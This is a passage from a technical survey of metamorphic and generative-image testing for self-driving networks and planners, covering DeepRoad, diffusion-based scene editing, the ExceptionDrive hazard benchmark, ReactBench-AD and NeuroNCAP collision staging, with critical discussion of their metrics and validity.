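DeepRoad was a response to the artificial look of DeepTest's filters, which make rain by drawing lines over a dry street. Zhang and colleagues argued that with such images nobody can tell whether the fault lies in the network or in the test. They generated the weather with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They trained it on sunny motorway driving from Udacity and 1,000 frames each from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain. No street appeared in both sunny and bad weather, so to keep the content intact, the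 training also rewarded the networks for recovering the original picture after turning it snowy and back.

DeepRoad uses the simple relation, with the allowance in degrees. It counted these failures for three Udacity networks:

| Network | Weather | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur | Snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
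| Rwightman | Snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn | Rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | Rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | Rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most stable network in both kinds of weather, although the other two had ranked above it in the contest, so accuracy in sunshine did not predict stability. In rain, however, Rwightman and Chauffeur look about equal with a 10-degree allowance and far apart with a 40-degree one, so the allowance affects the comparison between networks as well as the totals.

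Autumn's row for rain is odd because the count is the same at every allowance, which means that all 5,279 outputs moved by more than 40 degrees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is unstable because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. Another possibility is that Autumn steers by optical flow, the apparent motion between one frame and the next, and that flicker between separately generated frames disturbs it. In that case the generator would be causing the failures, not the rain.

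Both tests are open-loop, so neither would report a steady error of two degrees, which is below every allowance in the tables, even if that error took the car off the road.

Later work has mostly kept the relation and replaced the image generator. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes its test images with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion XL, but the network under test is still DAVE-2, which Nvidia released in 2016. In *AutoMT* (2025), language models choose a suitable relation and a diffusion editor then adds or replaces objects to match it. (ExceptionDrive also inserts single hazards into photographs.)

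### Edits inside a running simulator

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to closed-loop testing. Udacity's driving simulator renders the car's camera view. A network redraws that image with a different look, such as a forest or a dust storm, and a program checks that the road has kept its shape. The driving model receives only the redrawn image, but the simulator carries out the model's commands in the original world. Because the simulator has the car's exact position, a test can count as a failure whenever the car leaves its lane or hits something, and nobody has to choose $\lambda$.

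The team compared three ways of redrawing with diffusion models:

- Instruction-editing changes the whole image to follow a command such as "add trees".
- Inpainting keeps the pixels of the road and paints everything else anew.
- Inpainting with refinement adds a further pass over the whole picture, guided by the edges in the original, so that the old and new parts fit together.

All three are too slow to run live, at 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and they can redraw consecutive frames quite differently. The team therefore used them to make 2,000 before-and-after pairs for each look, then trained a smaller GAN on the pairs to imitate the change. The GAN takes 12.3 milliseconds per image. A 2,000-step test took 16.0 minutes with it and 15.7 minutes with no redrawing.

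For the validity check, another network marks every pixel in the original and redrawn images as road or not road. The program scores the similarity of the two resulting maps from 0 to 1 and discards the redrawn image if the score is below 0.9. It discarded about 48% of the instruction-edited images, 12% of the refined ones and under 1% of those made by plain inpainting.

To test the check itself, Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. Half the pairs had passed the check and half had failed it. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on an answer for 87 pairs:

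| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejects | 16 | 20 |

The paper gives a false-positive rate of 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. But the check accepted 3 of the 23 pairs that people called different, or 13%. A tester will care most about the 51 accepted images, of which 3, about 6%, showed a different road. The share could be higher among images that lead to failures, since a car shown a road that bends the wrong way is likely to leave its lane. The people judged images from the slow diffusion models, whereas the tests used images from the fast network.

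Baresi and colleagues listed 52 looks and measured how unfamiliar each one was. They trained a network to compress and rebuild the images that the driving models had learned from. Such a network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the size of its error serves as a measure of how far a look is OOD. They then picked three familiar looks (sunny, summer, afternoon), three in between (autumn, desert, winter) and three unfamiliar ones (dust storm, forest, night). Four lane-keeping models drove with each look and each way of redrawing, which makes 108 runs. Together they failed 600 times:

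| Method | Familiar | In between | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |
| All | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

The same models failed 31 times under the simulator's built-in weather and times of day. The paper reports that the new method found 20 times as many failures, but that figure compares total failures rather than failures per run.

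The models failed more often as images became less familiar, as one would expect if they depend on familiar scenery. But instruction-editing produced more than two-thirds of the failures, and people in a second survey rated its images the least realistic of the three. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the poor realism may have misled the models, and that the images were also further from the training data, with rebuilding errors of up to 0.218 against at most 0.082 for the other methods. These explanations are hard to separate, because an image that resembles no real street is also unlike the training data of any model that learned from real streets. The 189 failures with the inpainting methods are better evidence that the models depend on familiar scenery, since those images looked more realistic and seldom failed the road check.

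In a smaller trial, the team redrew the three camera views of InterFuser, an end-to-end model that also uses lidar, while it drove in CARLA. The check now covered pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights as well as the road. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles, but did neither with the original images. The redrawing itself may have contributed to the red-light violations. A map of which pixels belong to a traffic light does not show which lamp is lit, and the fast network redraws the whole frame, so a red light may have become less red.

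Training on the redrawn images also improved the four lane-keeping models, which made 35.2% fewer errors on average in weather and lighting produced by the simulator rather than the redrawing network.

### When the right answer changes too

Metamorphic testing assumes that changing a scene's appearance does not change the correct action. This assumption can fail if the editor erases a lane line the driving model needs, and a model that then drifts has not necessarily made a mistake. Baresi and colleagues' check would probably miss this, because it compares the road's outline, not its markings. He, Pittaluga and colleagues (2025) note in *LangDriveCTRL* that models that edit video directly may also insert objects nobody requested. A planner that brakes for such an object would fail the test even though it behaved correctly.

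The assumption that the recorded path stays correct can also fail when the edited image is perfect. A car braking from speed $v$ on a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second, it stops in about 16 metres on dry asphalt ($\mu = 0.7$) and 57 metres on packed snow ($\mu = 0.2$). To stop within 16 metres on snow, it would have to be travelling at 8 metres per second, so a good driver slows down and the path recorded in sunshine is no longer the right one.

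This matters less for DeepRoad because the networks it tests only steer, though even steering may need to change on a slippery road. Baresi and colleagues therefore left rain and snow out of their 52 looks. They kept dust storms, in which a careful driver would also slow down. But they judge a car by whether it stays in its lane, which it should do at any speed, so the need to slow down affects the validity of their verdict less than DeepRoad's.

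The objection is more serious for current planners, because they output a whole path, including speed. *The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the image generator Flux to redraw 2,304 real scenes in ten looks each, which made 23,040 test cases. Redrawing keeps the road layout the same, whereas real rainy recordings usually come from different streets than sunny ones, so a planner that does badly on them may be failing because of the layout rather than the rain. Three planners with different designs, including DiffusionDrive, often did much worse on the redrawn scenes. Their performance held up when the team replaced each planner's image network with DINOv3, a general-purpose network trained on a very large collection of images, and kept DINOv3's weights fixed while training the rest of the planner.

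The human driver's path is the reference for all ten visual styles, including heavy snow, and the score rewards progress along the route. A planner that sensibly slowed down for snow could therefore lose points. The styles also include a vintage photograph, digital noise and a toy-like imitation of the CARLA simulator. These look less like anything a car will encounter, but the assumption that the human's driving is still appropriate holds better for them, because changes such as a sepia tint don't affect the tires' grip.

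In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a video editor from a world model to change the weather in driving recordings. They warn that an edit that alters the lanes makes the original labels invalid, so they trained the editor with a reward for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. The reward measures how well each object's outline overlaps before and after the edit. But real snow covers lane markings and real fog hides pedestrians, so a faithful edit would score badly. They therefore computed the reward while the editor ran without a weather instruction, when the picture should stay the same. This teaches the editor not to move things, but it doesn't measure whether a snowy video still shows enough of the lane to drive by.

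### How often generated test images are invalid

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied invalid test images outside driving. They ran five programs that generate test images for classifiers of handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects. Each program starts from an image with a known label and changes it until the classifier gives a different answer. Riccio and Tonella then used two automatic checks and 220 human assessors to judge whether the resulting images were valid. An image was valid if a person could confidently assign it to one of the classes.

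The automatic checks accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people 78% of the time. (Baresi and colleagues' road check also matched people on 78% of pairs, 68 of 87, though the question was different.) But valid images often had the wrong label. Of the house numbers that people accepted, an average of only 38% still showed the original digit. With one generator, Sinvad, people accepted 90% of the house numbers but found the original digit in only 9% of those. In most of the classifier's supposed mistakes, therefore, the picture had become a good image of another digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly. The equivalent in driving is a convincing snowy street in which the road now bends the other way.

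Both checks compress and rebuild an image, and reject it if the rebuilt version is poor. They accepted all of Sinvad's pictures of everyday objects, but people accepted only 60% of the pictures on which they agreed with one another, and saw the rest as incoherent patches. People accepted 61% of the black-and-white house numbers from another generator, DeepJanus, but the checks rejected nearly all of them.

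That is a serious drawback for OOD testing, because such a check rejects images that are unlike the training data, which are the ones the tester wants. Baresi and colleagues used the same reconstruction error to choose unfamiliar appearances, and judged validity by comparing road shapes instead. Riccio and Tonella's percentages should not be applied to driving images, which are larger and come from different generators, but some plausible driving images probably have wrong labels too.

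### HorizonWeaver: training an editor to leave the rest alone

Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) designed *HorizonWeaver*, an image editor for street scenes, to make fewer invalid edits. They trained it partly on pairs of real photographs taken from almost the same spot in different seasons and weather. Where no real pair existed, they used another editor to alter a real photograph, then trained HorizonWeaver to turn the altered image back into the original, so that it learned to produce realistic pictures.

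To change a single object, the user draws a box around it and writes an instruction, such as replacing a car with a green truck. HorizonWeaver converts the words into numbers and attaches them to the pixels inside the box to mark where the change belongs. To discourage other changes, training requires the network to return the original picture when the mask is empty and there is no edit to make, and to recover the original after an edit and its reverse. A network could meet both requirements by never editing anything, so training also rewards pictures that match the requested description.

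HorizonWeaver's average pixel error was 0.103 on whole-scene edits of streets from a dataset it had not trained on, compared with 0.188 for the best of four other editors. In a survey, 26 participants preferred its image 61% of the time. Neither result shows whether the edit preserved a particular lane line, because a thin line covers very few pixels.

The paper's most practical result concerns map segmentation, in which a network turns camera images into an overhead map of features such as the road, crossings and stop lines. Soroco and colleagues trained one network on a random quarter of nuScenes and another on the same quarter plus copies that HorizonWeaver had edited to show different weather. They scored both by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by their combined area. The average over six classes rose from 0.186 to 0.248, which the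 paper reports as a 33% gain and is about 0.06 in absolute terms. The score for drivable road rose from 0.583 to 0.645. The score for stop lines rose from 0.061 to 0.106, but the predictions were still mostly wrong.

The gain suggests that the edited pictures kept enough of the street layout for the original map labels to remain useful. But some or all of it may have come from having more varied training images, which a cruder editor might also have provided. The experiment involved no planner, so it doesn't show whether a car would drive better. It also doesn't show that the edited images are fit for testing. Training can tolerate some wrong labels because the network learns from the average of many examples, but in a test, a single picture with a missing stop line can cause a correct model to be marked as failing.

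## ExceptionDrive: inserting hazards into real street photographs

DeepTest and its successors change how a street looks and assume that the right way to drive through it stays the same. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark whose edits change the right way to drive. It uses an image editor to add a hazard to real photographs from nuScenes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the car's path or a collapsed stretch of road, and compares the paths that seven planners choose with and without the hazard. Fail2Drive also pairs altered and unaltered scenes, but in the CARLA simulator. ExceptionDrive's pairs come from real camera images, which suits planners trained on real video.

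### From 850 scenes to 3,181 pairs

Luo and colleagues defined 21 kinds of hazard, which they call tasks. For each one, they specified which streets suit it, what the editor should add and where, which part of the road becomes unsafe, and which responses are acceptable. The right response depends on the hazard's position as much as its type. For a stopped vehicle, it may be to brake if the vehicle blocks the lane, to give way if it stands in a junction, or to drive round it if there is room.

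The scenes are made in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at the views from the car's cameras and judges whether the street suits the task. If so, it chooses a place for the hazard and writes an editing instruction for each view that should show it.
2. An image editor carries out the instructions, with orders to leave the road, the light and the other traffic alone.
3. A vision-language model reviews the result for realism, for agreement between the views, and for whether the hazard clearly calls for a response. People also look at low-scoring edits and at a random sample of accepted ones.
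4. Software based on BEVFormer, a network that turns camera images into an overhead map, marks the hazard on the ground as a four-cornered region. For a red light or a junction, the region is the area that the car must not enter.

The 850 scenes and 21 tasks gave 17,850 combinations, of which the first model found 3,446 suitable. The review kept 3,181 of these. People checked 168 accepted edits and passed 163, or 97%. At that rate, about 95 of the 3,181 pairs are faulty. A sample of this size can't rule out a fault rate of 7%, but even that would be far too low to explain the planners' results. (The full collection has 12,440 pairs because it includes rejected and unscreened edits, which the planner test leaves out.)

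Other teams have found that inserting objects is error-prone. In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark that uses roadside cameras, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts to remove a vehicle but only 76.7% of attempts to add one. An added vehicle needs the right lane, heading, size, lighting and contact with the ground, and it can blend in well but be the wrong size for its position. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that generative editing can "fail silently", such as by altering other road users. Its team had two people inspect every edited image, rather than a sample of about 5%.

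### Scoring a plan when there is no correct path

The usual open-loop score compares a planner's path with the human driver's recorded one. It doesn't work for these edited scenes because the recorded path may run straight through the inserted hazard, in which case a planner would get a perfect score for hitting the hazard and lose points for stopping. The recorded path can't be replaced with a single correct one, since slowing, stopping and going around may all be acceptable.

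Luo and colleagues therefore score the plan against the hazard. They sweep the outline of the car along the planned path, which gives the strip of road that the car would cover. For scene $i$, let $u_i$ be 1 if this strip touches the hazard region and 0 if it doesn't. Let $d_i$ be the shortest distance between the strip and the region, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ the clearance that the task requires. Unsafe Rate (UR) is the share of plans that enter the region:

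$$\mathrm{UR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_i.$$

Hazard Clearance Compliance (HCC) gives partial credit for a narrow miss and full credit from the required clearance upwards:

$$\mathrm{HCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-u_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\,1\right).$$

Hazard Proximity Response (HPR) is highest when the plan keeps exactly the required clearance, so it also marks down a plan that keeps too far away:

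$$\mathrm{HPR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-u_i)\,\frac{d_{\text{safe}}}{|d_i-d_{\text{safe}}|+d_{\text{safe}}}.$$

Suppose that the required clearance is 2 metres and that four plans leave 0, 1, 2 and 4 metres:

| Clearance | Enters the region? | HCC | HPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | No | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 m | No | 1 | 1 |
| 4 m | No | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average | UR = 25% | 62.5% | 54.2% |

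HPR is higher for the inadequate 1-metre gap than for the generous 4-metre one, so Luo and colleagues rely on UR and HCC to judge safety.

Counterfactual Trajectory Shift (CTS) is the average distance in metres between the car's planned positions in the edited scene and in the original at the same moments. It doesn't measure direction, so a plan that moves 2 metres towards a pedestrian has the same CTS as one that moves 2 metres away.

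These measures account only for the hazard, so a plan can get a perfect score by driving onto the pavement to avoid a hole, or by never moving. The hazard region also stays fixed for the whole plan. If a planner slows to let a pedestrian cross and then drives through the place where the pedestrian was, UR counts this as an intrusion.

### What the seven planners did

Four of the planners (Impromptu VLA, OmniDrive, AutoVLA and LightEMMA) build on vision-language models, while ST-P3, VAD and DrivoR do not. The last column of the table is HCC divided by the share of plans that stayed out of the region. It shows the average share of the required clearance that those plans kept, ignoring any excess.

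| Planner | UR (%) | HCC (%) | HPR (%) | CTS (m) | Clearance kept when outside the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11 | 21.03 | 18.59 | 1.57 | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92 | 19.64 | 18.87 | 2.20 | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 79.51 | 18.66 | 18.04 | 1.68 | 91% |
| VAD | 80.26 | 13.89 | 13.47 | 1.68 | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 81.93 | 10.37 | 11.26 | 1.97 | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83.36 | 9.52 | 9.84 | 1.40 | 57% |
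| DrivoR | 92.13 | 4.86 | 5.42 | 1.25 | 62% |

Every planner entered the hazard region in more than 78% of the scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but was not the safest. AutoVLA changed its path more than ST-P3 did but scored half as well. Luo and colleagues found that some plans shifted in the wrong direction and others shifted too little.

The hazard's type made surprisingly little difference. The next table gives the HCC of four planners in each family of tasks.

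| Family | Share of scenes | ST-P3 | Impromptu VLA | AutoVLA | DrivoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden emergence | 25.6% | 20.0 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Bypass and gap conflict | 25.0% | 17.5 | 20.0 | 10.2 | 2.6 |
| Lane blockage | 19.8% | 19.9 | 20.3 | 12.9 | 4.6 |
| Road-surface hazard | 17.0% | 21.2 | 20.0 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Intersection conflict | 9.1% | 24.8 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 3.9 |
| Signal and rule conflict | 3.6% | 22.9 | 20.1 | 9.8 | 5.5 |

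Impromptu VLA's scores across families all lie within 2.5 points of each other, whereas a planner that recognised pedestrians but not holes in the road should do much better in some families than in others. This may be because the scores depend mostly on the direction and distance the planner would have travelled anyway, and only slightly on the inserted hazard.

### Why ST-P3 scores best

ST-P3's first place is unexpected because it dates from 2022 and is the oldest of the seven. Its lead in UR over Impromptu VLA is only about 26 scenes out of 3,181, which could be due to chance.

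The most likely reason ST-P3 matches the newest planners, despite its age, is that it plans short paths. A path that ends after 10 metres can't enter a hazard 15 metres away, even if the planner hasn't detected it. The published scores fit this explanation. HCC exceeds HPR only if plans tend to keep more than the required clearance, and ST-P3 has the largest gap, at 2.4 points. It also responded to the edits mainly by changing how far it drove (by 1.55 metres on average), with little swerving (0.24 metres). However, hazards well to one side of its path would produce a similar gap between HCC and HPR.

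Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, found this pattern in a different planner, DiffusionDrive. They compared how far six planners, not including ST-P3, planned to drive with how far the human drove in the same scene. DiffusionDrive's plans covered only half the human's distance. At 8 metres per second, its plans hit a nearby pedestrian in 7.6% of cases, and in 9.2% when the team had erased the pedestrian from the picture, so most of its apparent safety did not come from seeing the pedestrian.

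The planning horizon may add to the effect. ST-P3 plans three seconds ahead and AutoVLA five. At 8 metres per second, the two extra seconds add 16 metres of road where the car could meet the hazard. The main ExceptionDrive paper doesn't state a common cut-off for the planning horizon.

Familiarity with nuScenes is a weaker explanation, because VAD and OmniDrive were also trained on it and did worse. However, the 850 scenes make up the full official training and validation sets, and 700 of them are for training. A planner trained on nuScenes has probably seen most of these streets without the hazard and learned to reproduce the human's path through them. Some failures may come from memorizing a particular street, which would not happen on a new one.

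### What the planners would have done anyway

A high UR doesn't show how much the planner reacted to the hazard. Suppose 80 of 100 plans enter the region. If all 100 plans for the original photographs cross the same patch of road, seeing the hazard prevented 20 collisions. If 80 cross it, seeing the hazard made no difference, and if 70 do, it added 10 collisions. The main paper doesn't report how many of the original plans cross the region, but Luo and colleagues could calculate this from the plans and regions they already have, without running a planner again.

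Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) do report it in *ReactBench-AD*. They placed a pedestrian or a stationary car exactly where the front of the recorded car would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. They then scored two plans against that object, one made with the object in view and one made from the original images. The difference between the two scores is the effect of seeing the object. The test uses recordings from the planning benchmark NAVSIM and from Nvidia, so that most of the models drive on the kind of data they were trained on.

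The table shows how often the plan was safe when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead. A plan counts as safe if the car has no at-fault collision and, on NAVSIM, stays on the road.

| Model | Recordings | Safe, pedestrian not shown (%) | Safe, pedestrian shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia | 2.3 | 38.0 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Nvidia | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.3 | 1.3 |
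| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.3 | 0.7 |

DriveWAM and SimWAM build on video-generation networks, and the other four are VLA models. Only Nvidia's two Alpamayo models reacted meaningfully to the inserted hazards, and the better one still produced an unsafe plan in 62% of cases.

AutoVLA stayed out of the hazard region in 18% of ExceptionDrive's scenes, but it produced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the other test's scenes with a pedestrian directly in its path. The tests differ in their streets, hazards and rules, but the comparison suggests that AutoVLA would have avoided many of ExceptionDrive's hazards even if it hadn't reacted to them, so UR would overstate how well it handles hazards.

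Yang and colleagues reached a similar result by erasing real pedestrians instead of adding artificial ones. They took 246 scenes and gave each planner a false speed of 4 or 8 metres per second, because the car was standing still in most of the recordings. In 787 cases, the plan made with the pedestrian erased came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. When the pedestrian was restored, the planner avoided them in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). A plan counted as avoiding the pedestrian if it moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

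These two tests support ExceptionDrive's general finding that current planners react weakly to hazards in their way, but they don't show that ST-P3 would hit 78% of such hazards on the road.

### Reactions to the edit rather than the hazard

A planner may change its path because of the hazard or because of another change the editor made, such as a smudged lane line. To separate the two effects, a tester could run a control in which the same editor adds a harmless object of about the same size, such as a bicycle leaning against a house, and measure how far the plan moves. The main paper describes no such control, so CTS combines both effects.

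Yang and colleagues ran a control of this kind for erasure. When they used the same filling-in software on patches of empty road, the plans moved only 5% to 17% as far as they did when a pedestrian was erased. But plans can also move a lot without good reason. For all six planners, erasing a pedestrian moved the plans only 0.23 to 0.47 times as far as darkening the photographs to imitate night. An average shift of 1.25 to 2.20 metres in ExceptionDrive is therefore not good evidence that the planners noticed the hazards.

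The opposite worry is that a planner ignores the hazard because it looks fake. Theodoridis and colleagues ran an ordinary object detector on their edited images, and it found 99.3% of the inserted people and cars, so the objects were at least recognisable. They also selected 308 unedited photographs in which a real car stood 5 to 15 metres ahead, and gave three of the models a false speed high enough for their own car to hit it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, gentle braking of 3 metres per second squared would have been enough, yet at most 1% of the plans were safe. At 2 seconds, 23% to 29% were. Fake-looking objects can't account for these failures, but the speed was artificial, since the cars taking the photographs were almost stationary.

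### Whether the car could have stopped

A test is unfair if no driver could have passed it. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, about the limit for a passenger car on a dry road, needs $10^2/(2 \times 8) = 6.25$ metres to stop. If the editor puts a fallen tree 5 metres ahead and there is no room to steer round it, the car will hit the tree and fail the test even if it brakes perfectly. Seyam and colleagues discarded staged attacks if they could find no way to escape them. Luo and colleagues use the screening model to reject ambiguous conflicts, but the main paper gives no speeds, distances or stopping calculations.

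In ReactBench-AD, the time to impact $\tau$ is known, so the condition is simple. At speed $v$, the object is $v\tau$ away and the stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$, where $a$ is the braking rate. The car can stop if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le v\tau, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v \le 2a\tau.$$

This allows a speed of 8 metres per second (29 kilometres per hour) with half a second to go, and 58 kilometres per hour with a full second. No car in the test was going faster than 40 kilometres per hour, so Theodoridis and colleagues found unavoidable collisions only at half a second, in 22% of the NAVSIM scenes and 28% of the Nvidia ones. Leaving these scenes out changed the measured effect of seeing the object by at most 0.2 percentage points. Unavoidable collisions could be more common in ExceptionDrive, where a quarter of the scenes are sudden emergences, the type most likely to produce them. But the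 planners did about as badly on blocked lanes, which usually leave more time, so unavoidable collisions are probably not the main cause of the high UR.

### Placing the hazard on the road

Both UR and HCC depend on knowing where the hazard is. An editing model that follows written instructions returns a picture, not a position, so someone has to work out the position from the picture afterwards. On a flat road, a camera at height $h$ with focal length $f$ (in pixels) shows a point on the ground at distance

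$$z = \frac{fh}{y},$$

where $y$ is the number of pixels between that point and the horizon. With $f = 1{,}200$ and $h = 1.5$ metres, an object that touches the road 120 pixels below the horizon is 15 metres away. At 90 pixels it is 20 metres away. An error of 30 pixels in finding the bottom of the object moves the hazard by 5 metres, which can turn a collision into a safe stop or the reverse.

ExceptionDrive uses BEVFormer for this step. In its standard form, BEVFormer detects the nuScenes object classes, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic cones. It should locate an inserted pedestrian fairly well, but it has no class for a collapsed road surface, and Fail2Drive found that detectors can miss solid objects that fit none of their classes. Luo and colleagues check each region against the intended location, the camera views and the camera calibration, which should catch gross errors. The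 main paper doesn't report how accurate the final regions are.

A different program has a better way of placing objects, although its purpose is to make training data for a detector and not to test planners. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, settle the geometry before the editor draws anything. A vision-language model picks a spot in the image, and a solver combines it with the camera's calibration, the shape of the road and the usual size of such an object to make a three-dimensional box. The box, projected back into the image, shows the editor where to draw. Because the editor may still draw the object slightly too large or too far to the left, a second vision-language model then finds the object in the finished picture, and the program refits the box to match. (The edited picture becomes the first frame of a generated video.)

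The refitted box marks what is in the picture rather than what was requested, which matters because image editors sometimes change nothing. When Yao and colleagues had the agent plan all its edits at once and gave it no feedback, the program accepted the edit in 117 of 1,248 insertions even though the target area hadn't changed. Each left a box around an object that didn't exist. A planner test with the same fault would penalise a car for driving over empty road.

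The method still relies on knowing the object's usual size. That is easy for a bus or a motorcycle but not for a landslide, so the method would help with only some of ExceptionDrive's hazards. ReactBench-AD avoids the problem by rendering 3D models of known size at a chosen position, but it covers a much narrower range of hazards.

### Hazards that appear from nowhere

Many planners use several recent frames as well as the current one. ExceptionDrive keeps what Luo and colleagues call the "historical information" the same for the original and edited scenes. If this includes earlier camera images, a fallen tree added to the scene appears only in the latest frame. Such a sudden appearance is realistic for a child who runs out from behind a van, but not for a tree. A planner that discounts an object seen in only one frame may be correctly filtering out noise.

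This is probably not the main reason for failure, at least for AutoVLA. The model reads four frames from each camera, and it hardly reacted even though Theodoridis and colleagues also drew their objects into the earlier frames, in the right place for each moment.

An editor that treats each frame separately may change an inserted object's colour or shape from one frame to the next. *Mirage* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a diffusion model that processes a whole clip together. A program first renders a three-dimensional model of a vehicle into a reconstructed street, where the vehicle has the right position in every frame but the wrong light and no proper shadow. The diffusion model then corrects the light and shadow across the clip. An earlier system, R3D2, made the same correction one frame at a time, and its vehicles gradually changed appearance.

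To measure steadiness, the team shifted each frame according to the movement in the real video and compared it with its neighbour. In close-up crops of the vehicle, the error was 1.119 for R3D2, 0.874 for Mirage and 0.801 for the plain rendered vehicle with no correction. Mirage's vehicles look more realistic than the plain rendered ones, but the correction adds some flicker. No planner test has included Mirage, so it is unknown whether either amount of flicker would affect a driving model.

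### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

Luo and colleagues also used their list of tasks to build a Reminder Agent, a vision-language model that writes a short record of each scene, stating whether there is a hazard, what kind it is and what strategy to adopt. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reads the record and chooses one of five strategies, such as slowing down, stopping or preparing to go round. Adding the record raised the share of scenes in which Qwen chose an acceptable strategy from 51.86% to 70.71%, and reduced the share in which it was not cautious enough from 45.53% to 29.18%.

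The improvement is large, but the test favours caution. If both percentages refer to the same scenes, then almost every remaining error was a lack of caution, and only about 0.1% were errors of any other kind. A model that always chose to stop might therefore score very well. The team would have to report how often Qwen brakes in the unedited scenes to show whether the reminders improve its judgement or just make it brake more often. The Reminder Agent also works from the same list of hazards that the editor used, which gives it guidance about what to look for that it would not have on a real road.

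Describing the right response doesn't guarantee a safe path either. The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but most of the plans didn't slow down enough. The team then replaced the text with an order to stop immediately. When the object was two seconds away, this raised Alpamayo 1.5's rate of collision-free plans by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but the model still collided in more than half the scenes. The order had little effect on Alpamayo 2.

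Training on edited scenes helped more. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, and left the part that interprets the image unchanged. For each scene with an object in the way, they computed a target path that followed the human's route but braked to stop a metre short of the object. They mixed in equal numbers of ordinary scenes and of scenes with an object safely off to one side, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake at any trace of editing. On the 308 photographs of real stationary cars, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, and the model's score on ordinary driving fell by only 0.2 points out of 100. The part that interprets the image had apparently been detecting the obstacles already. The result is rare direct evidence that what a planner learns from edited pictures carries over to real ones, although the false speeds mean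 that it isn't yet evidence about a moving car.

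## NeuroNCAP and RiskStage: staging collisions in reconstructed streets

ExceptionDrive tests a planner at a single moment and ends once the planner has drawn its path. In a reconstructed street, the drive can continue. The tester puts another vehicle on a collision course, and the planner drives in closed loop. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) became the model for such tests. It bases its scenarios on those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that crash-tests new cars and also rates how well they avoid crashes.

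### Driving through a recording

NeuroNCAP starts from 14 recordings in the nuScenes validation set, each about 20 seconds long. For each one, a neural radiance field called NeuRAD learns the appearance of the street and of the vehicles in it. The simulator then repeats four steps until the car crashes or the scenario ends:

1. NeuRAD renders what the car's cameras would show from its current position.
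2. The planner turns these images into a path for the next few seconds.
3. A controller converts the path into a steering angle and an acceleration.
4. A simple physical model moves the car one step forward.

The physical model treats the car as a bicycle with wheelbase $L$. At speed $v$ and steering angle $\delta$, its heading $\theta$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \frac{v \tan\delta}{L}.$$

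With a wheelbase of 3 metres and a steering angle of 5 degrees, a car moving at 10 metres per second turns by about 17 degrees per second, which requires a sideways acceleration of 2.9 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the same steering angle requires 11.7 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. The model leaves out friction, so the simulated car still makes the turn, and a fast swerve that succeeds in the simulator could end in a skid on the road.

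To stage a collision, Ljungbergh and colleagues remove all the moving road users and bring one back as the attacker. They choose only vehicles that the original cameras saw closely enough, and from the right sides, to render well. If the tested car keeps its speed and steering, it will crash after about four seconds. There are three types of scenario:

- In a stationary scenario, a vehicle stands in the car's lane, and the car can brake or go round it.
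- In a frontal scenario, an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the car has to steer away.
- In a side scenario, a vehicle crosses from the left or right, and the car can brake or get past before it arrives.

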